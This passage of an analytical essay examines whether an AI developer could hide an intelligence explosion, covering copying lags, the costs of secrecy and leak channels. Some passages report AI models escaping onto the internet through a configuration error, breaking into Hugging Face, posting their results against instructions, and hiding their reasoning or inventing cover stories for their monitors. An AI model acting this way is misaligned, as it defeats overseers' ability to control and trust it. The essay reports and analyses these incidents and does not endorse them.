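When Pilz and colleagues relax their assumptions, the leaders mostly do even better. Leaders have increased their spending faster than others, and they can hire more of the best researchers. They have also become more secretive. OpenAI published details of the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Advances made inside such companies spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. This secrecy looks like the kind of new barrier to sharing that would weaken Hanson's historical precedent. In a footnote, Pilz and colleagues add that leaders might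 one day use their better models as automated researchers to improve their efficiency further.

A performance ceiling, by contrast, helps rivals catch up. Programs that recognize handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that extra money could buy almost no improvement, so others could match the leaders. Nobody knows whether AI research has a ceiling that a leader would reach early enough to help its rivals.

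Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that access to advanced chips and memory limits Chinese developers, and that China's supposed advantages in talent, electricity and data matter much less. If so, seeing all of the leading American work would help Chinese developers only as far as their chips allowed. It would probably do more for another American company with enormous data centres, so the claim that developers can match the work they see is more plausible for the few largest developers than for the rest.

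Even running a finished model can take more hardware than most people have. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox. The report covers Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone may download. The model's weights fill about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's set-up for running it requires 64 or more specialized chips. The best open-weight model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top one on the index Mozilla used.

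### Lags between released models

Open-weight models provide some of the best measurements of copying lags, since both the models and their release dates are public. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general capability index and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so the measurement date can matter a good deal. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

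The research group Epoch AI has found similar lags with its own index, estimating the average at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. On narrower skills, open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The cybersecurity lag may have shortened. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts it at four to seven months for recent models, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

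These figures probably understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, sometimes without meaning to. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi suspected that Kimi K3 also did better on benchmarks than it would in practice, and guessed that it was six months behind overall.

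Raschka's figures for how far open models lagged at release show no clear trend since 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. But a lag of the same length gives the leader a bigger advantage when progress speeds up. Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier open models had been, thezvi wrote, "but the months are denser now". If the time capability takes to double is halved and the copying lag doesn't change, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is squared.

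According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they could complete, and that closed models doubled that length every 5.5 months. With these figures, the formula puts closed models ahead by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.7. Mozilla also estimated that open models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. There is reason to doubt this, because Mozilla campaigns for open models and Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose by a month between its two measurements.

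Followers don't need a leak to keep up this well. Some use distillation, and they can buy some of their materials. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new datasets and training environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises), and close followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount.

### The distance to internal models

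All of these measurements compare released models. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. Suppose a leader uses a model internally for *h* months before releasing it. An outsider with the best open-weight model is *L* + *h* months behind the leader's researchers, where *L* is the measured lag between released models. If *L* and *h* are both three months and capability doubles every three months, the leader's researchers have a fourfold advantage, but a comparison of released models shows only a twofold one. If capability doubles every month, the advantage is 64-fold and the comparison shows only an eightfold one. The larger figure matters more in an intelligence explosion, because the internal model helps to build its successor.

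Followers have internal models too, so the distance between two developers' best models is *L* plus the leader's release delay minus the follower's. Released models therefore understate that distance only when the leader waits longer. The leader probably does, because a follower needs to release quickly to win users, while a leader whose model speeds up its own research can benefit from it without selling it.

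Claude Mythos Preview shows how far restricting access can help. Anthropic announced the model in spring 2026 but gave access only to selected organizations that defend computer systems. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, reported for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete cyberattacks on its own. Its Chinese developer had come close to matching Mythos Preview, even though the public never had access to that model. Counting from the announcement understates the lag, because early customers were already testing Mythos Preview in March.

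Keeping models internal could lengthen *L* itself, because a follower that learns from a leader's outputs can't start until it can use the leader's model. Today's lags come from a period in which the leading companies sold access to most of their best models within months. They might stop doing so in an explosion.

The lag of open-weight models can also overstate the leader's advantage, because its closest competitor is usually another closed developer. Another item on Hanson's list is that the best competitor's lead over the second best shrinks as the number of competitors grows. A developer a year ahead of every open-weight model might be only weeks ahead of its nearest rival, and in a local explosion it would have to pull far ahead of both.

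### Where hiding makes the difference

In a shared explosion, the leader's advantage stays small because rivals can copy its work quickly compared with the doubling time. Such an explosion can happen even when every developer can see what the others are doing, so the third step of the five-step argument, that an explosion requires rivals who cannot see the leader's work, is false in this case.

Whether a developer must hide its work to achieve a local explosion depends on how large an advantage counts as leaving everyone else far behind. Qian put a similar question to people in Washington who wanted a bigger American lead over China, and nobody had a clear answer. The answer also varies by field. Pilz and colleagues note that where one side's gain is another's loss, as in high-speed trading, even a slight advantage can bring outsized rewards.

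Suppose the leader needs a hundredfold advantage, which takes 6.6 doublings, and that rivals need three months to copy its work if they can see everything and six months if it hides its work. Secrecy then decides the outcome only if the leader's capability doubles every two to four weeks. If doubling takes less time, the leader gets its hundredfold advantage without hiding anything. If it takes more, even hiding its work isn't enough. At the 5.5-month doubling time that Mozilla estimated for task length, a hundredfold advantage would require a copying lag of about three years, which is closer to the four years between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests than to any of the lags measured between AI models.

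## What secrecy costs a developer and why it may still pay

In the formula for a leader's advantage, the leader improves just as fast whether it hides its work or publishes it, but hiding may slow it down. Suppose secrecy raises the copying lag from three months to six. If the leader's doubling time stays the same, it completes twice as many doublings in each lag. It would gain nothing if secrecy also doubled the doubling time. So even a developer certain of keeping its secret would have to consider how much progress and money it would give up.

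### Improvements that come from other people

Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, expected the loss to be large. She had attended a Singularity Summit, a conference run by the institute where Yudkowsky worked, and disagreed with the idea that one AI project might leave everyone else behind.

Grace's example is writing. An inventor who kept writing private would have only their own notes to read, while people who shared a writing system would soon have access to much more. Someone who foresaw the invention might have missed this and expected the inventor to gain a superhuman memory, collect all the world's knowledge, use it to make more and eventually take over. If nobody shared anything, she reasoned, each person would start out knowing less than a cave dweller and probably end up knowing about as much as one.

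Sharing an invention lets the inventor use what other people add to it, and tools also get better as people use them. Grace concluded that a group that hid its innovations and tried to build on them alone would probably grow more slowly than the rest of the economy combined. A group that kept its own work secret but went on learning from everyone else would still lose the improvements that come from use, which she thought made up a lot of the progress in technologies like software.

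This second group is in a better position than Grace's conclusion suggests. Suppose the world's AI researchers make 100 units of progress a year and one developer contributes 20 of them. If everyone publishes, everyone advances by 100. If the developer stops publishing, the others can't build on its ideas, so their output falls from 80 units to, say, 70, and they advance by only that amount. The developer still reads their work, so it advances by 90, their 70 plus its own 20. Secrecy has slowed the developer by a tenth and everyone else by nearly a third. Even if a lack of outside users halved the developer's own output, it would advance by 80 and stay ahead.

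The numbers are invented, but a developer that can use everything outsiders publish will always have those results plus its own. So Grace's argument gives a good reason to expect a secretive developer to progress more slowly than it could have without secrecy. It doesn't show that the developer would fall behind outsiders, unless its designs have become so different from theirs that it can no longer use their results.

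Reading others' research without publishing also works less well the more developers do it. If five developers each made 20 units of progress and all of them hid everything, each would advance by 20 units instead of 100, and none would gain on the others. The leading companies already publish much less than they did in 2019, so a developer that stopped publishing today would lose less if others retaliated, but it would also have less published research to learn from.

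### When AI systems do the improving

Grace assumes that improvement comes from far more people than one company could employ. But a company with enough chips can now run thousands of copies of a model, which can act as researchers and as users of one another's tools.

This labour already seems to count for a lot. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times the code means much less than eight times the research. But under standard economic assumptions, every model tried by Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. By autumn, according to The Indian Express, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about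 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. These were informal self-reports, and the measured pace of progress had only about doubled.

The loss of outside users probably matters least for tools that do AI research, because the people who build them also use them all day. A company can find the faults in its own coding agent from its own records, but it has much less evidence of how its AI fails in medicine or law. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a researcher at a leading company says that AI companies have far less expertise in every field other than AI, which gives them a strong incentive to trade with the rest of the world. A developer could perhaps get through an intelligence explosion without this expertise and then need it afterwards to use its AI in other fields.

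Part of Grace's argument still holds even if AI systems do all of the research, because testing ideas takes computing power. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 11 of them named computing power as a possible limit on automated research. If a developer owns a tenth of the world's AI chips and hides an idea, nobody will test or extend that idea on the other nine tenths. Copies of one model are also likely to miss the same things, which a rival's model or an outside academic might notice.

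AI systems don't yet do all of the research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Anthropic told METR the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, with little fully autonomous work so far. Such a company still depends on human ideas, including those of people it doesn't employ.

Grace allowed that none of this would matter if a project needed only a few days to become as productive as the rest of the world combined, because outsiders would have no time to contribute anything useful. She had seen no good evidence that progress would be that fast.

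### Customers, investors and recruits

A developer that keeps its models to itself also gives up sales. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company that stopped selling for a year would forgo about nine times its total revenue from all earlier years. Much of that money pays for the chips the company needs for its research.

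However, serving customers uses chips that could be used for AI research. One interviewee told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. If that is right, and if the company can't buy more chips, it should turn away any customer who pays less than ten times what the computing costs. Ten of the 25 interviewees mentioned this trade-off as a reason to keep research-capable models internal.

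A company can also hide its best model and go on selling weaker ones. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model it had promised for 2024 but didn't release that year. Anthropic was reportedly using Opus to produce training data for a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and to judge Sonnet's answers during training. Sonnet's customers were therefore paying for some of Opus's abilities without access to it. Anthropic had little reason to sell them Opus itself, since large models cost more to run. It charged $75 per million tokens (fragments of text) for output from the previous Opus and $15 for Sonnet.

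A company may withhold a model for reasons unrelated to secrecy. In leaked drafts quoted by The Decoder, the developer of Mythos called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and promised to make it more efficient before any general release.

A developer can also keep some of the income by selling to a few chosen customers. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 organizations. By June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that the leading companies were converging on selective access for their models with the strongest hacking skills. This strategy limits who can use a model or train a copy on its outputs, but it reveals that the model exists.

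Secrecy makes investors harder to satisfy. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that people overrate the chance of secrecy, because AI companies must raise another $20 billion every year and need growing revenue to do it. Financial pressure came up in ten interviews and was the most common reason interviewees gave for expecting public release.

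*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses whether private investors would fund an intelligence explosion despite the secrecy. It estimates the cost at between $70 million and $2 trillion, with $10–100 billion as its main case. Private investors have funded projects of that size before, including the Channel Tunnel ($21 billion in today's money) and the Gorgon gas project ($54 billion), and OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. These precedents are only partly reassuring, because investors can inspect a tunnel, while a secretive AI company would have to either ask investors to trust it or show them its results privately, which would let more people in on the secret.

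The post also suggests that companies build in public because it helps them hire. Talented researchers can earn a decent salary in many places, so the status that a company gets from a well-known product helps attract them. Secrecy should hurt hiring less as AI systems take over more of the work, although the few people a company still needed would probably have the most choice of employer.

Most of these costs depend on how long the secret has to last. A company with plenty of cash could go six months without new investors, and perhaps without its best customers, but six years would be much harder. Fast progress shortens the time a secret has to last, so it lowers the cost of secrecy as well as making it more valuable.

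### Fewer people who need to know

The post's main argument is that most of the workers in an intelligence explosion would be AI systems. This is meant to answer the usual reason for doubting that a company could hide one, which is that it would take enormous resources, so hundreds of employees would know, and hundreds of people can't keep a secret.

It asks the reader to imagine being a researcher on a secret military project in North Korea. You can't leave the site for years. You take regular lie-detector tests, somebody monitors every conversation, and you suspect that the news you hear about other parts of the project is false. Many autocracies would like to run all of their secret projects this way, but these measures are expensive and make people less productive. Most of them would be cheap with AI workers, because the company can record everything the AIs read and write, question them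 as often as it likes and erase their memories afterwards.

A small group of scientists could then direct thousands of AI workers. The company might reassign employees it no longer needed, so that a sudden wave of departures wouldn't make outsiders suspicious. AI assistants would give the remaining staff only the information they needed for a task. Restricting information this way normally slows a project down, because one team can't use what another has learned, but the assistants might prevent much of that delay. One reviewer of the post doubted that companies would treat their staff this way or change their habits so quickly. The post's author thought these objections were reasonable but minor.

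A developer can't rely on its AI workers to keep secrets if it can't control them. The post takes for granted that AI systems can't leave their workplace, but in 2026 some did. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI system exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, unreleased models were also responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Such a break-in can reveal a model its developer hasn't announced. Mills's sources added that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the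 people monitoring them. The post concedes in a footnote that recording what goes on inside an AI system is different from understanding it.

A company might accept the drawbacks and risks of secrecy for several reasons. Its rivals might race harder if they learned that an intelligence explosion had begun, because they would expect the winner to take everything. Nick Bostrom similarly worries that openness makes a race closer. A hostile state might steal the AI and, if it had enough chips to run it, quickly close the gap. The public might panic about catastrophe or lost jobs, and the government might then order the company to slow down or stop.

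A company might keep its progress secret from its own government, or with that government's help. If it feared nationalization, it would want to hide its progress from the state. But a government that expected a huge strategic advantage from superintelligence might impose secrecy itself, as governments usually do with large military projects, and could also fund the work. The company would then not need to raise money from investors, but the government would know about its progress, so this arrangement wouldn't help a company that mainly feared nationalization.

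The post also lists objections to its own case. A developer might need to learn from customers to train powerful models, and it would need to keep raising money. Staff might talk, and enormous data centres are hard to hide. Chinese intelligence would probably find out anyway, which would give the American government less reason to insist on a covert project. The post concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

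### Competition from cheaper models

A commenter on the post thought that competition would undermine the plan. Slightly worse AI systems are often cheap or free to download, and good enough for most purposes. The commenter had heard that some Chinese developers deliberately stay slightly behind because copying costs much less than leading. If so, having the most intelligent AI would be worth less than the post assumes, and investors would have less reason to pay for a secret lead. The author answered that competition was already strong and hadn't stopped people from investing heavily in AI. The commenter replied that they would invest even more without competition.

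When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, Logan Graham of Anthropic expected other companies to release similar models in six to 18 months, Axios reported. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview after about five months. But by October, Anthropic had finished training three more internal models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

A secretive developer may lose sales to cheaper models, since a customer who needs routine letters written may see no difference between the best model and an older one. But if the developer uses its best model for AI research, even a modest advantage can compound, so cheaper rivals would threaten its sales more than its lead.

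The commenter's argument can also support secrecy. If customers will pay little extra for the best model, a company loses little by keeping it to itself. Todd's figures suggest that this isn't yet the case, because the leading companies' revenue has grown faster each year despite what Todd calls fierce competition from open source. Competition has so far hurt those companies less than the commenter feared, so it would cost them more to stop selling their best models.

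### What developers withheld in 2026

In interviews in August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked whether companies would release AI that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected public release. The other six gave more complicated answers, for example that it would vary by company. The most common reason for expecting internal use, which came up in 12 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors.

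These were forecasts by a small group that the researchers did not choose at random. The researchers invited 182 people, found many of them through work on self-improving AI, and used Claude to sort the answers. By "internal", the interviewees generally meant that a company would not sell or release the model, though it might still show it to a government. Seven thought governments would step in to prevent companies from keeping such AI to themselves, and one expected the FBI to raid them. A company could do everything the ten predicted and still announce that the model existed and how good it was.

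Anthropic did roughly that in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company disclosed in a risk report that it had a model apparently more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it. Anthropic had finished training this model, Model 2, only in July. The public learned of Models 3 and 4 from METR on 5 November, at most about three months after Anthropic finished training them. Even without a leak, the existence of these models stayed secret for only weeks or a few months.

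Later that month Mills reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that both OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Employees were debating whether to stop releasing the most advanced models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Infobae noted that neither company has announced such a policy. According to Business Today's summary, some insiders favoured a compromise in which the companies would offer outsiders products for business, science and mathematics without giving them the models' full abilities.

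Mills's report is good evidence that a gap in capability exists but gives little indication of its size. Outsiders had already seen what some of the models could do, since OpenAI and Anthropic had publicized the models' mathematics. The report contains nothing that would help a rival build such a model. It also gives a motive for withholding models that is missing from the post's main list, which is that employees think they are unsafe to release. The post mentions safety in a footnote, as a possible cover story. A company could say it needs time to stop its model from cheating on tasks, while using the model for research. Nobody has shown that OpenAI or Anthropic is doing this, and the employees' alarm seems genuine. But a model kept back for safety can speed up its developer's research as much as one kept back to beat competitors. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model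 internal doesn't make it safe.

The clearest case of secrecy about methods is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). During an 11-week investigation, METR saw test scores for internal models, figures for training compute and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees. It then gave Anthropic a report of roughly 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR could reveal that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

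METR could still publish its main conclusions about the speed-up, which outsiders who looked only at released models could have missed. As thezvi pointed out, a single jump in capability with Mythos, followed by improvement at the old rate, could explain the released models, but the internal models rule out that explanation. A company trying to hide the start of an explosion would be unlikely to have invited METR in, and according to ETV Bharat, Anthropic began the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

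Anthropic has been slightly less open about its pace than about its models' existence. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. The gap between 1.97 and two is tiny compared with the uncertainty, but it mattered because Anthropic had set itself a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

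Hiding methods also makes a company harder to believe. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it attributed the model's gains to human research, but admitted that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public. The redactions in November had a similar effect. METR reported finding no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident of this. Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding, so rivals know how fast the company has been improving but have much less evidence about whether it can keep accelerating.

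## How AI work becomes known to outsiders

Anthropic could decide which of METR's findings to keep private, but a developer has much less control over most other ways information gets out. The fourth step of the argument relies on those other ways. It is the claim that networked information makes it impossible to keep rivals ignorant for long. People applied this idea to governments long before anyone applied it to AI companies.

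### Forecasts that secrecy would crumble

In the late 1990s, the science fiction writer David Brin forecast that traditional notions of secrecy would crumble early in the next century. He returned to the forecast in *World Cyberwar And the Inevitability of Radical Transparency*, an article in Metro Silicon Valley, after WikiLeaks, a site for leaked documents, released about 250,000 American diplomatic cables. He wrote that cameras were getting smaller and cheaper every year and that citizens had become more demanding.

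Much of Brin's case was about what ought to happen. He thought markets, democracy, science and justice work only when everyone can see what is going on, so anyone who wants extended secrecy should have to justify it. He accepted that some could justify it, and that few people expected an army to operate entirely in the open. He also thought a singularity highly likely, so he evidently didn't see the end of secrecy as an obstacle to one.

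*The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (Swire, 2015) examines how long intelligence agencies can keep secrets. The American classification system dates from the Cold War and assumes that secrets can last 25 or 50 years. Peter Swire, a professor who had served on a government review of surveillance, asked what would follow if important secrets often came out within months or a few years.

*The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, a preview of the paper published by Just Security, gives three reasons why secrets now come out sooner. First, computing lets anyone publish leaked files without a newspaper's help, and lets amateurs pool small clues, as hobbyists do when they track spy satellites from the ground. Second, technical staff view leakers differently from intelligence officials. None of the officials Swire spoke to called Edward Snowden, who leaked the surveillance programmes of the National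 Security Agency (NSA), a whistleblower, but a leader at a large Silicon Valley company told Swire that more than 90% of its employees would. Third, spy agencies used to listen passively to separate Soviet networks, but now they break into the same phones and software that everybody uses, and the owners may notice.

The first two causes apply at least as well to AI companies as to spies. The third has only a loose counterpart, which is that AI companies earn money by letting strangers, including competitors, use the systems they want to protect.

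Swire's phrase also suggests a way to calculate how short-lived secrets would have to be for the fourth step to hold. If secrets have a half-life *h*, the share still hidden after a time *t* is 2^(−t/h). After four months, 99% of secrets would still be hidden if the half-life were 25 years, and 79% if it were one year. The half-life would have to fall to about five weeks for nine in ten secrets to come out in that time. Even if Brin and Swire are both right about the trend, a short intelligence explosion could therefore finish before most of its secrets were out.

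### Papers, people and the press

A developer that publishes a paper or its code reveals its methods. It chooses when to publish, but others can then copy the methods very quickly. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 and a paper on how it was trained. Within a week, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley announced that they had reproduced the central effect in a much smaller model, on a number puzzle, for less than $30 of computing. Their model was far weaker than R1, but the result confirmed that the published method worked.

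Employees who change jobs also carry methods with them. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first main stage of training a language model. Such employees can't lawfully bring documents, but they remember which experiments failed. California, where most of the leading companies are based, doesn't enforce contracts that ban employees from joining a competitor.

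Hiring can spread knowledge within weeks of a resignation, but one recruit knows only part of what a company does, and methods go out of date. If progress speeds up, six-month-old knowledge will be worth less than it is now. Coxon's next move, on 8 September 2026, was to leave the industry altogether because of the risks of AI, and Anthropic's alignment science lead publicly agreed with him the next day. Outsiders learned that insiders were worried, which might alarm a government but wouldn't help anyone train a model.

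Journalists tend to reveal that a project exists and what its models can do, because sources can explain those things in a conversation. Mills's report on unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic is an example. Journalists are also good at finding out about money. Anthropic gave regulators a confidential draft of its share-sale documents on 1 June 2026 and published a version on 26 October. According to Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, the published version confirmed a series of earlier Reuters exclusives about some of its contents, including details of the company's growth and financial performance. Readers couldn't check those reports until the company published.

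Whistleblowers usually come forward about danger or wrongdoing, so they too are more likely to reveal that a model exists and how it behaves than how to build it. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, from May 2025, argued that companies should guarantee whistleblowers protection, partly because deceptive companies would then be more likely to be exposed.

AI systems can also leak information. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model disobeyed instructions by publicly posting its own benchmark results, and that the company disclosed this at least ten weeks later.

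### Copying through paid access, and theft

Through distillation, a rival can gain some of a model's capabilities without a leak, by paying for access and training its own model on the outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to carry out more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during this activity, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

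Copying a model through customer access could be one of the fastest ways for outsiders to learn from a developer's work, but the developer can prevent this by keeping its best model internal. If it sells access only to trusted customers, it still has to distinguish those who use the model heavily from those who are copying it.

Theft can expose technology that a developer never sells. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Between May 2022 and April 2023 Ding had copied more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI technology, including the design of its chips and the software that links them into supercomputers. The public learned of the theft when prosecutors announced the first charges in March 2024, nearly two years after the copying began.

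Theft can reveal a developer's secret to one rival without the public circulation described in the fourth step. The thief's client may learn the secret at once, while everyone else learns nothing, because the thief and the client want to keep it secret too. Thefts are also hard to count, since the victim may never notice.

Model weights can also leak. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA models with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. A developer trying to hide an intelligence explosion would not share weights with many outsiders, as Meta did. But weights kept inside a company are also at risk. Transformer describes AI companies' cybersecurity as lacking and warns that a malicious employee could use an internal model to hand its own weights to a foreign government.

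### Buildings, power and chips

Satellite images, power contracts and chip purchases reveal that a project exists and roughly how large it is. *The End of Secrecy?* (Kaspar 2001), a study by a US Air Force officer, gives an early example from commercial satellites. In April 1986, while Moscow was suppressing rumours of an accident at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, American government satellites photographed the damage. ABC News broadcast the same view from a commercial satellite 24 hours after Pentagon analysts first saw it. The broadcast pictures were blurry, but by 2001 companies were selling images with one-metre resolution, sharp enough to distinguish types of aircraft.

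A large data centre is much easier to find than an aircraft. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center photographed xAI's data centre in Memphis from the air. The company had applied for a permit for 15 gas turbines, but the photographs showed 35, and thermal images indicated that 33 were running.

Outsiders can also learn about AI work from contracts. On 8 November 2026 the Financial Times reported a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators to supply Anthropic, about six weeks after the parties had reached it, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Reuters repeated the story but couldn't verify it. Generators and buildings take much longer than six weeks to deliver, so rivals can learn about computing capacity before the developer has it. A leaked test score, by contrast, gives them information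 about a model that already exists.

A data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a new model. A developer could start an intelligence explosion by moving chips it already owned from the first use to the second. According to The Indian Express, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Anyone who had tracked only the company's buildings and chips would probably have missed the acceleration.

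### What the law makes companies disclose

Three American states have advanced AI laws that mention internal use: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. When Transformer reviewed them in the summer of 2026, only California's was in force. It requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report on those risks to the state's emergency services office every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

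An earlier version of the Californian bill would have made these reports public, but legislators dropped the requirement after companies fiercely opposed it. The law sets no minimum standard for what the reports contain, and a single adviser reviews them. From January 2028, auditors in Illinois will check whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not whether the plans are adequate. Even the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models apparently fell below the incident-reporting threshold in all three laws. A few officials might learn from a quarterly report that a strong internal model existed, but rivals would learn almost nothing.

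A stock market listing reveals more, because a company that sells shares to the public has to describe its finances and the risks it faces. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company may first submit drafts confidentially, but must make them public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors.

Anthropic stayed in that private stage for nearly five months. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, the company's table of contractual obligations, which would show how much computing it had committed to buy, was blank in the first draft, in five confidential amendments and in the first public version. Anthropic filled it in on 2 November, with a total of $895.4 billion. Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion. Observer notes that substantially all of it was for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due by the end of September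 2027.

Outsiders had only much smaller figures. In early September, Anthropic's announcements added up to more than $180 billion, and Reuters reported that month that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. These totals aren't strictly comparable with the filing's because they cover different periods, and some of the commitments in the filing run to 2045. Still, a competitor who relied on announcements could have badly underestimated Anthropic's plans.

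In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi pointed out that readers could also work out the third-quarter results the company had left blank from other figures in the first public version. This is a small example of the piecing together of clues that Swire described. thezvi also concluded from the document that Anthropic's core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed.

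The amendments also disclosed how fast that plan was going. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the threshold for AI-accelerated research in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

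Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had already missed one this way, and the amended document also said that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

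If the wording of 2 November was accurate, the public learned of this determination within about eight days. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company had promised to publish more about its acceleration soon, so the share sale may have brought the news forward by only a few weeks. But a few weeks could matter in an intelligence explosion, and a company that wasn't selling shares would have been freer to wait.

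The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Forecasts for those models were among the material that the company had removed from METR's report, so rivals can't check the basis for its expectation. They know that Anthropic has been late to recognize its own acceleration before, and disclosure laws can't make a company report acceleration it hasn't noticed.

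### How long a shared secret lasts

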